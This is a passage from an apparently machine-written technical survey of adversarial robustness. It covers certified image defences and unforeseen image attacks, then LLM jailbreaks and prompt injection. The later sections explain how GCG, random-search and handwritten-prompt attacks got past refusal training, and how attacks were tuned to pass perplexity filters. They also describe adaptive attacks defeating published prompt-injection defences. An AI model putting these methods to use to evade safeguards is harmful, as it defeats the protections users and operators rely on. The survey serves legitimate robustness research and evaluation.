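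With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58. The inequality depends on the length of the shift but not on how the attacker chose it, so it holds for an attacker with the weights, an attacker with a perfect surrogate, and attacks not yet invented.

The defender can only estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even a correct certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer may still be wrong. The classifier $f$ also has to work well on very noisy images, which usually reduces accuracy on clean ones.

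Other certified methods avoid sampling by bounding the network's outputs over the whole ball. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model of this kind with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. However, the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The loss of clean accuracy is much smaller on MNIST, where Croce and Hein tested a certified network with 98.38% clean accuracy and a proven lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy. It had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of any MNIST network in their study.

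A certificate also holds only for the perturbations its proof covers. The smoothing radius of 0.58 is an L2 distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, three times the radius. An attacker can therefore leave the certified region while staying within the standard L-infinity limit. Shifting the whole image one pixel to the left will usually exceed both the L2 radius and the L-infinity limit.

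## Why attacks outside a fixed perturbation set are harder to stop

If a 32×32 image is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it one pixel to the left changes one column of pixels from 0 to 255 and leaves the rest the same. Nobody would notice, but the change to each of those pixels is about 32 times the usual L-infinity budget of 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift changes 96 values (32 pixels in three colours) by 1 each, an L2 distance of $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$, while the farthest corner of the standard L-infinity ball is only 1.74 away. Raising the budget to 255 would cover the shift, but the ball would then contain every possible image.

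Robust accuracy over a set $S$ measures the model's behaviour only on $S$. Robustness over $S$ implies robustness over any subset of $S$, but not over sets that extend outside it. For example, a classifier that was right on every image in the balls around the test images, and wrong on all other images, would have 100% robust accuracy over those balls.

A network trained to resist one kind of perturbation can remain almost undefended against another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy against them. They then let the attacker choose, for each image, between such a change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to 3 pixels. Accuracy fell to 8.7%. Against rotations and shifts alone it was about 9%, compared with 5.9%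 for an undefended network, so the training added about three percentage points. The attacker tries all the small rotations and shifts, which requires no gradients. People can easily see a 30-degree rotation, unlike a one-pixel shift, but it rarely stops them from recognising the object.

### More kinds of change than a defender can list

Developers can also train the network on rotations and shifts. When Tramèr and Boneh did this, accuracy rose to 65.7% against an attacker who could use either those or pixel changes. They then let the attacker combine the two, for example by using half the permitted rotation and shift with half the permitted pixel change. Accuracy dropped to 56.0%, and on MNIST it dropped from 83.8% to 62.6%. The network had trained on both kinds of change, but not on combinations of them. Each additional kind of change also makes training longer, because the developer has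 to run another attack on every image.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures how well defences cope with changes absent from their training. The original version had four new attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 under the same title, with eighteen new attacks and one older one.

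Each attack is a formula $A(x, \delta)$ that alters an image $x$ according to a list of settings $\delta$. In the Snow attack, the settings are the brightness of individual snowflakes. Elastic warps the image, Wood overlays rings like those in a tree trunk, and Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons. The attacker runs PGD on the settings instead of the pixels and limits the size of $\delta$. The benchmark's main score is a model's average accuracy over eight of these attacks at medium strength.

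| Model | No attack | PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L-infinity changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 changes | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against L-infinity changes | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, trained against L-infinity changes | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
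| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training helps with attacks it never included, as the three ResNet-50 rows show. Among adversarially trained models, the L-infinity score and the unforeseen score also tend to rise together. Across the whole table, however, the L-infinity score predicts the unforeseen score poorly. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has no measured L-infinity robustness, yet its unforeseen score is within about three points of that of an adversarially trained relative that keeps 58.0% accuracy under L-infinity attack. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The same relative keeps 47.9% accuracy against Wood but 2.5% against Kaleidoscope.

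The top score of 27.7% may be too high. DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a very large collection of images without labels, keeps 15.3% accuracy under PGD in the L-infinity ball. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to the stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.0%. The unforeseen attacks use ordinary PGD to choose their settings, so a better search might lower the 27.7% as well.

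*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each, including warping, colour changes and changes to a JPEG encoding. Defences had improved on average, but every one did worse than random guessing against the attack that hurt it most. A year later, the best defence on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 3.3% on its worst attack. That figure depends partly on how strong the testers made the strongest settings, since a single result out of 180 determines it. The worst case still matters, because an attacker who can try several kinds of change will look for it.

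### Kinds of robustness that conflict

A complete list of attacks might not be enough either, because a model may have to rely on different features to resist different changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial task. Each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and a list of numbers. The first number, $x_0$, equals $y$ most of the time. The other $d$ numbers are Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean $y\eta$, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

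With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, $\eta$ is 0.02, so each weak number is almost pure noise. But their sum averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, and its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore use either $x_0$ or the sum.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.04$ can barely affect $x_0$, but can change each of the 10,000 weak numbers by 0.04, which moves their sum from 200 to −200. An L1 attacker has a limit on the total size of its changes. If that limit is 2, the attacker can change $x_0$ from $+1$ to $-1$, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses $x_0$ therefore resists the L-infinity attacker but fails against the L1 attacker, while one that uses the sum resists only the L1 attacker.

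A cleverer rule can't escape this. Consider an example with label $+1$ after the L-infinity attack: $x_0$ is usually $+1$, and the weak numbers average −0.02. Now consider an example with label $-1$ after the L1 attacker has reversed $x_0$. Again $x_0$ is usually $+1$, and the weak numbers average −0.02. The two kinds of example have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are the error rates under the two attacks, then for every possible classifier

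$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_\infty + R_1) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

A model that always answered $+1$ would do as well. Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same bound for L-infinity changes paired with rotations and shifts. The spatial attacker hides $x_0$ by moving it to one of $N$ positions among the weak numbers. The bound is then $\tfrac12$ minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

On real images the conflict was much milder. The researchers trained networks on both kinds of change by running both attacks on each training image and keeping the more damaging result. The table gives accuracy when the attacker may use either kind. For the last column, they trained a separate network against each kind of attack and tested it against that same kind. The column shows the lower of the two scores, which is the most a single network could be expected to reach if there were no conflict.

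| Dataset and permitted changes | Trained on L-infinity only | Trained on the other kind only | Trained on both | Ceiling without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity or L1 | 16.4% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity or rotation and shift | 8.7% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity or rotation and shift | 0.2% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

Training on both kinds recovers most of the loss and leaves a gap of five to eight points. The theorem shows that a total conflict is possible, but the experiments suggest that natural images are far from it. Some of the remaining gap may come from too little data rather than from a conflict. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on both kinds reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they had probably memorised many of them, and more data might have helped. Consistent with this, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a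 CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes averaged 41.5% accuracy on unforeseen attacks, while one trained on a thousand times as many images, produced by a diffusion model, averaged 51.5%. The second network also trained with a smaller budget, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

Training too heavily against one kind of attack can reduce robustness to others. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with steadily larger L-infinity budgets, and scored each network against each test attack as a percentage of what training directly against that attack could achieve. As the budget increased from 4 to 32 levels, the L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average score over six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 13 points, which probably accounts for part of the drop in the average but cannot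 explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

### Someone has to check the label

Without a distance limit, an attack may change an image so much that the original label no longer applies, and the model's "wrong" answer may correctly describe the altered image. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The unrestricted version includes every image that people and the model label differently, while the perceptual version includes only natural images altered in ways people can't see. A sticker that makes a model misread a stop sign belongs only to the unrestricted version, because people can see the sticker and still recognise the sign.

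Certificates are difficult to extend to either version because neither has a boundary that a computer can check. Randomized smoothing yields a proof because the length of a shift is a number that fits into an inequality. To certify a model over "every image that a person would still call a cat", the defender would need a formula for what a person would call a cat, and that formula could itself be used as the classifier.

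These attacks are also harder to compare with each other. Snow and Elastic have size limits in different units, so a tester has to decide what counts as medium snow and medium warping, and the ranking of defences can depend on that choice. For example, Kang and colleagues report that a network trained against L2 changes appeared to resist Elastic at small sizes but lost its accuracy at larger ones.

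The only reliable way to check whether an attack preserves an image's label is to show people the image. Kaufmann and colleagues asked four raters to label each image from a list of options that included "corrupted", and took the majority answer. People labelled 95.4% of clean images correctly and 91.2% of attacked ones, so most of the attacks left the label intact. They did worse on Glitch, which greys the image and shifts its colours within horizontal bars. Raters labelled 80.2% of those images correctly and marked 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous. If a model fails on an image in that 16%, it isn't clear that it has made a mistake. The raters had an easier task than the models, which choose among 1,000 classes, but that doesn't explain a gap as wide as the one between the raters' 91% accuracy and the models' 28%.

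Such a study has to be repeated for each new attack, and whenever an old attack is used on a new model, because the attacker will end up with different images. These raters earned five cents a label, so four labels on each of 1,000 images cost $200. That is affordable for a final evaluation but far too expensive for a training loop that makes a new attacked version of every image at every pass.

### Training against changes people would not see

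Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the human judge with a neural network. Their distance measure, LPIPS, runs two images through a classifier and compares the outputs of its internal layers. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of all those outputs for image $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates, then

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 .$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with the limit placed on a perceptual distance defined by a neural network. Projecting an image back inside the limit is difficult because the distance depends on the network, so the attacker instead maximises the loss minus a penalty that grows once the distance exceeds the limit. The permitted set covers most small pixel changes, warps and recolourings.

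On 100 ImageNet classes, PAT reached 32.5% accuracy against an attacker who could use any of five kinds of change: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. Its training had included none of the five directly. Training against L2 changes gave 12.3% accuracy, and training against L-infinity changes gave 0.5%.

PAT assumes that LPIPS matches human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by asking people how visible seven types of adversarial change were, and found a good correlation. But a correlation across known attacks doesn't guarantee agreement on every image, and an attacker needs only the images where the two differ. PAT is also not designed to protect against visible changes that leave the correct label unchanged, such as the road-sign stickers. Even among attacks limited by LPIPS, the strongest reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

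Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, also object that the LPIPS attack is stronger than the five test attacks and contains much of what they can do. PAT had therefore trained on a harder problem, and the test attacks were mostly not new to it. The later ImageNet-UA results support this. On the benchmark's unforeseen attacks, again with 100 classes, PAT averaged 26.2% and the best L2-trained network 25.0%. (The paper's text gives 22.6% for that baseline, but its detailed table gives 25.0%.) PAT also kept slightly more clean accuracy, so it is still better, but by a much smaller margin than the original test suggested.

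Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal reserve "unforeseen" for an attacker whose set $T$ strictly contains the set $S$ used in training, and ask how much worse the model can do on $T$. They split the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier $g$, and define the variation of the features over $T$ as

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2 \Big].$$

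This is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two permitted versions of the same image, averaged over images. Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the expected losses under the worst changes in each set. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T),$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the output of $g$ can change as the features change, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The reasoning is short. The worst image in $S$ and the worst image in $T$ both belong to $T$, so on average their features are at most $V(h,T)$ apart, and the two rates turn that distance into a limit on the difference in loss.

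The inequality is correct, but the defender can't evaluate its right-hand side without knowing $T$, which an unforeseen attacker keeps hidden. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some function links the variation over $S$ to the variation over $T$, so that reducing the first also reduces the second. This is plausible if $T$ is a slightly larger ball than $S$, but nothing guarantees it if $S$ is a ball of small pixel changes and $T$ includes shifting the image by one pixel. The bound also limits only the gap between two losses, not their size, so a useless feature extractor that ignored its input would have no variation and no gap.

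The idea seems to work as a guide to training. Adding the variation over $S$ as a penalty to PAT raised its ImageNet-UA average from 26.2% to 29.5%, though clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues found larger gains on CIFAR-10. A method that learns to generate noise to make a network robust to several norms at once averaged 51.1% on unforeseen attacks, compared with 39.8% for training against L-infinity changes and 45.8% for training against L2 changes. Combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, raised the average from 41.4% to 47.4%. Broader training therefore improves robustness to changes that it leaves out, although no method here comes near human accuracy.

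Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that no single model is likely to resist all present and future attacks. They want designers to specify how quickly a deployed model must be updated after a new kind of attack appears, how much accuracy the update must restore, and how much accuracy it may lose on older attacks. This is close to how people maintain other security software, but someone has to notice the attack, and users are exposed until the update arrives.

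### New kinds of change without gradients

An attacker who goes outside the fixed perturbation set may not need access to the model's internals either. The clearest case is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity changes, because it really is robust to changes within its training limit. They had reported, based on gradient attacks, that it also held up well against L2 changes. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the same network with attacks that use only its predicted labels.

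| Permitted change | Attack | What the attacker uses | Accuracy, L-infinity-trained | Accuracy, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | Best of many | Anything | 88% | 0% |
| L2 distance of 1.5 | Iterative gradient attack | Gradients | 88% | 13% |
| L2 distance of 1.5 | Boundary Attack | Labels | 37% | 21% |
| 12 pixels, any amount | Random black and white dots | Labels | 56% | 91% |
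| 12 pixels, any amount | Pointwise Attack | Labels | 0% | 19% |

The Pointwise Attack is even simpler than the Boundary Attack. It scatters black and white dots over the digit until the model gets it wrong, then restores the original pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the answer is still wrong. It typically had to change 4 of the 784 pixels to fool the L-infinity-trained network and 9 to fool the undefended one, so training against L-infinity changes had made the model more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

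Tramèr and Boneh found the cause by looking at the network's first layer. It had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, roughly

$$z = \max\big(0,\ \alpha\,(x - 0.3)\big).$$

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with value 0. An L-infinity attacker can raise them to 0.3 at most, which leaves $z$ at 0, so the model is genuinely robust to these changes. An attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount can raise one to 0.9, which makes $z$ nonzero. But the slope of $z$ is also 0 for pixel values from 0 to 0.3, so a gradient attack can't detect that a larger change would work.

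Both causes of failure are present here. The successful inputs lay outside the set used in training, so the network could be easy to fool even if the 88% for the L-infinity ball was right. Masking also weakened the gradient tests outside the ball, which is why the earlier L2 result had looked reassuring. The same problem returned when Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on L-infinity, L1 and L2 changes together. The networks again learned the threshold and seemed to resist all three types of change, but gradient-free attacks cut one network's accuracy to 52%.

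Schott and colleagues proposed a different kind of classifier, which learns a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. It kept 80% accuracy at the L2 limit and 78% at the 12-pixel limit, but only 8% at the L-infinity limit. A version that first turned every pixel black or white kept 77% at the L-infinity limit but only 39% at the L2 limit. Neither version was robust to all three types of attack, even on a dataset that many researchers considered too easy.

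Black-box attacks can still be difficult outside a fixed perturbation ball. Larger photographs give an attacker more ways to alter an image, but too many to search at random. In one test of the ImageNet-UA attacks, trying 1,000 random attack settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while optimising the settings with PGD reduced it to 7.2%. Using a surrogate model helped only a little. Against an adversarially trained transformer, average accuracy was 58.2% with random settings, 50.4% with settings transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50, and 21.4% with settings found using the model's own gradients.

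Attackers can search better with image generators. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture by removing noise in steps from a compressed representation of it. The attacker converts the original photograph into a partly noisy representation and runs the last five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attacker nudges the representation in directions that raise the target model's score for a wrong label, estimating these directions from queries with a score-based method such as NES. The remaining steps clean up the image, so the nudges tend to appear as altered texture instead of static. The attack limits the size of each nudge but not the distance between the final image and the original.

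With at most 720 queries per photograph, the attack reduced average accuracy across eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%. The best surrogate-based diffusion attack in the comparison reduced it to 17.7%, with worse image quality. Attacks were much more effective with access to the classifier's scores: on ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 10.3% after 720 queries with scores, but only to 45.2% after 7,200 queries with labels alone. The label-only attack stops at the decision boundary, and many of its images returned to the correct label when saved in ordinary 8-bit colour.

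Undefended classifiers are a weak test of any attack, since Square Attack already fools them quickly inside the perturbation ball. The results on adversarially trained networks are more interesting, because the method cut average accuracy across four of them from 83.2% to 9.6%. But all four are older Inception-family networks, of the kind that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained against single-step attacks. Multi-step white-box attacks inside the ball had already defeated networks trained that way, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against a current network trained with PGD.

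It also remains hard to tell whether an attacked image still fits its original label. Chen and colleagues rely mainly on FID, which measures how closely the statistics of one collection of images match those of another. Lower is better, and their attacked photographs scored 59.6, close to the 57.8 of the clean ones. A good FID means that the collection looks like natural photographs, but it still would if some of the dogs had turned into convincing cats. Steering the generator towards the runner-up label cut average accuracy further, to 6.1%, but raised FID to 67.4. The researchers warn that this steering can bring features of the other class into the picture, so some of the extra successes may be images that the classifier labelled correctly.

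## Language models, where any text is an allowed attack

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets the forbidden answer anyway, and the attacker is the chatbot's user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. A model that manages a user's inbox might then forward private messages to a stranger.

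Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that a decade of work on small pixel changes left that problem largely unsolved, and that language models are harder to defend in almost every way. The attacker may write any text, a successful attack is hard to define, and gradients are much less useful for finding attacks.

### What changes when the input is text

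In image attacks, a limit on pixel changes keeps the correct label the same. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks don't need such a limit, because some answers are forbidden whatever the input. For example, a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb, whether the prompt is a polite question, a poem or a page of random symbols.

An attacker also gains little by hiding an attack, because people don't check what goes into a language model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* and propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead of the input.

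If $M(P)$ is the model's reply to a prompt $P$, and $R$ is a forbidden request, the attacker's task is to

$$\text{find any } P \ \text{ such that } \ J(M(P), R) = \text{yes},$$

where $J$ is a judge who decides whether the reply really fulfils the request. With images, this check was a comparison of two labels. Early work on jailbreaks replaced it with a search for stock phrases in the reply, and most researchers now give the job to a second language model. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack can fool the judge along with the target. And a defence that screens replies with a model similar to the judge will look nearly perfect, since it makes the same mistakes.

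Automated grading can substantially overcount successful jailbreaks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people review 630 replies that GPT-4o had marked as harmful after automated attacks. The reviewers rejected that label for 166 of them, often because the reply answered only part of the request or had nothing to do with it. Prompt injections are easier to score, because a program can check whether the model carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

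The trouble with gradients comes from the way a language model reads text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each one by a list of numbers. The model has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But the smallest change an attacker can make is to replace one token with another, which replaces the whole list. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the lists for the old token and the new one, and $L$ is the attacker's loss, the gradient predicts a change of

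$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla L .$$

This prediction is accurate when $e_b$ is very close to $e_a$. PGD can take arbitrarily small steps when perturbing an image, but a text attacker has to move from one token's embedding to another's, and the prediction is often wrong over that distance.

The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. It searches for a short string that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A 20-token string and a vocabulary of about 32,000 allow about 640,000 single-token replacements. GCG tries 512 of them at each of 500 steps, which requires about 256,000 evaluations of the model. Jain and colleagues estimate that it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an image attack. The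 resulting string is usually gibberish. Rando and colleagues say that such searches are close to random search in efficiency, and that the strongest attacks on language models now often come from people.

They also discuss the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers altogether, while an image classifier must sometimes answer "cat" and sometimes not. They reply that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including as answers to a series of innocent questions, so a ban on revealing it is just as hard to define and test.

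### A model trained against the gradient attack

In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) adapted adversarial training to language models. GCG needed 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters. Their training made 500 updates with eight attacks each, so producing a new attack each time would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. Instead, they kept a pool of 180 attacks and ran GCG for five steps on eight of them before each update. The whole run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

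They called the method R2D2, for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. For an attacked prompt $x$, let $t$ be the reply the attacker wants and $r$ a fixed refusal. The training loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p(r \mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{chat}} .$$

The first term penalises the model for making the attacker's reply likely, the second rewards it for refusing, and the third is ordinary training on conversations, which keeps the model useful. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the trained model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta known for refusing often. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and warned that training might have to include several kinds of attack.

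In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked the same model without gradients. All three had helped design Square Attack, which also used random search. Here they applied random search to text, using the probability of the reply's first token as the score, and combined it with manually written prompts. They tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the reply ten out of ten.

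| Attack on R2D2 | What the attacker uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 6% |
| PAIR, in which a language model refines the prompt | Replies | 48% |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | Replies | 61% |
| Standard handwritten prompt | Replies | 8% |
| The same, with random search | Token probabilities | 12% |
| Handwritten prompt of a different form | Replies | 90% |
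| The same, with random search | Token probabilities | 100% |

The first three rates come from *HarmBench*, which used different requests and a different judge, so small differences between them and the other rates mean little. The gap between 6% and 100% is far too large to come from those changes. A model trained against a white-box attack withstood that attack but failed on every request against an attacker who saw only probabilities.

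Random search contributed little, though. With the standard prompt, it raised the success rate from 8% to 12%, or two more requests out of 50. Changing the form of the prompt raised the rate to 90% without any search, and random search then succeeded on the remaining five requests. R2D2 was trained on too narrow a set of attacks. Each was a request followed by an optimized string, and the model learned to refuse inputs of that form. Similarly, the MNIST network withstood small changes to every pixel but failed when an attacker altered a few pixels a lot. Nothing in the table suggests that GCG missed many successful strings of the trained form, and an attacker with the weights could have typed the different prompt as easily as one without them.

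Search mattered more on other models. The standard prompt alone never worked on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Random search raised the success rate to 50%, and a better starting point for the search raised it to 100%. The form of prompt that defeated R2D2 was less effective on Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues fitted their attack to each model, and report that no single approach worked well on all of them. Their default prompt had no success against GPT-4o, while one rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests before any search. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

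Random search was impossible when a company hid the probabilities, so the researchers tried strings they had found on GPT-4. These strings worked for every request with Claude 3 Sonnet and for none with Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family.

### Filters for gibberish

Since GCG produces strings that no person would write, a defender can look for text that is too improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens,

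$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose scores low and random tokens score in the thousands.

A long prompt can hide a short burst of nonsense. If 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 random ones with a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 69. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that checks ten tokens at a time, so that the nonsense stands out.

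They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard list of harmful requests, so every request on the list passes the filter when no adversarial string is attached. Both filters caught essentially all of the GCG attacks on five models, but the ten-token version also flagged about 9% of harmless instructions on average, and 16% with one of the models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google's account of its own defences, that code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity. In their tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produces readable text.

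The perplexity filter therefore detects a by-product of one search method. A persuasive paragraph passes the filter, whether a person writes it or a language model writes it on an attacker's behalf. R2D2 and the perplexity filter both did best against the attack that requires the most access, and both had little effect on attackers who were skilled at phrasing their requests.

A white-box attacker who knows about the filter can try to produce text that passes it, and the results of such attacks changed within about a year. Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss so that the attack would search for strings that were both effective and fluent. The search did not achieve both. At the highest fluency weight that left the attack at all effective, only about 20% of the strings passed the ten-token filter. Jain and colleagues suggested that filters might be stronger for text than they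 had been for images.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports a successful attack against a filter of this kind, on a strongly safety-trained Llama 2 model. The attack used random search and considered only strings that the filter would accept. The earlier attack therefore failed at least partly because its search was weak. The comparison is imperfect because the later filter let through 99.9% of the validation texts, which makes it much looser than one that stops 9% of harmless instructions. But few companies could reject 9% of harmless requests, so the looser filter is closer to one that somebody would use.

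### Conversations with people

R2D2 and the perplexity filters faced single-message attacks, but most people who use a chatbot send several messages. Li and colleagues hired experienced testers to jailbreak four defended models through an ordinary chat window, without access to weights or probabilities. For each of 240 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, up to three testers worked separately, with 30 minutes each. Another person checked every success, and GPT-4o then checked it again.

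All four defences aim to work against any attack. R2D2 is not among them because it was trained against a particular one. RR, also known as Circuit Breakers, and the related commercial defence CYGNET disrupt a model's internal activity when the model starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains a model against changes to its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to stop and refuse partway through an answer.

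| Defence | People, several messages | Any of six automated attacks | GCG alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The automated results for CYGNET come from its designers' paper and may have used different instructions to the model, so that row is the least reliable comparison. The middle column counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked on it, which favours the automated attacks, yet people still did better against every defence. The automated results also ranked the defences badly, since CYGNET looked stronger than RR but human testers broke it more often.

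Li and colleagues do not claim that the comparison between people and programs was fair. The testers could send many messages while the programs sent one, and about 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message. The study therefore can't show how much of the testers' success came from using human attackers and how much came from allowing a conversation. People also cost orders of magnitude more than the programs. On the other hand, the 30-minute limit favoured the defences, because a real attacker would probably want the answer to one request and could spend a week on it.

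PAIR, which uses only the model's replies, succeeded on 5.4% of requests against RR and 5.8% against LAT, each about twice the rate of GCG, a white-box attack. In image tests, a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is a sign of masked gradients. It is much weaker evidence here, because GCG's difficulty with discrete text is enough to explain the result.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

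The largest test so far is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which came out in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. Its fourteen authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, took twelve published defences and chose for each one the attack they thought most likely to work. They had four kinds:

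- GCG, which they ran on one defence only.
- Reinforcement learning, in which one language model writes attacks on another and learns from a score for each attempt.
- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- A public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Of the four families of defence, the first adds text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording optimized against known jailbreaks. The second family retrains the model on examples of attacks. The third uses a separate classifier to screen the model's inputs or outputs for attacks.

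The fourth kind of defence relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the data must have prompted it rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

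The table compares each defence's result against a fixed list of attacks with its result against an adaptive attack. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The other defences with a figure in the fixed-list column used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Family | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
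| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| | StruQ | – | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
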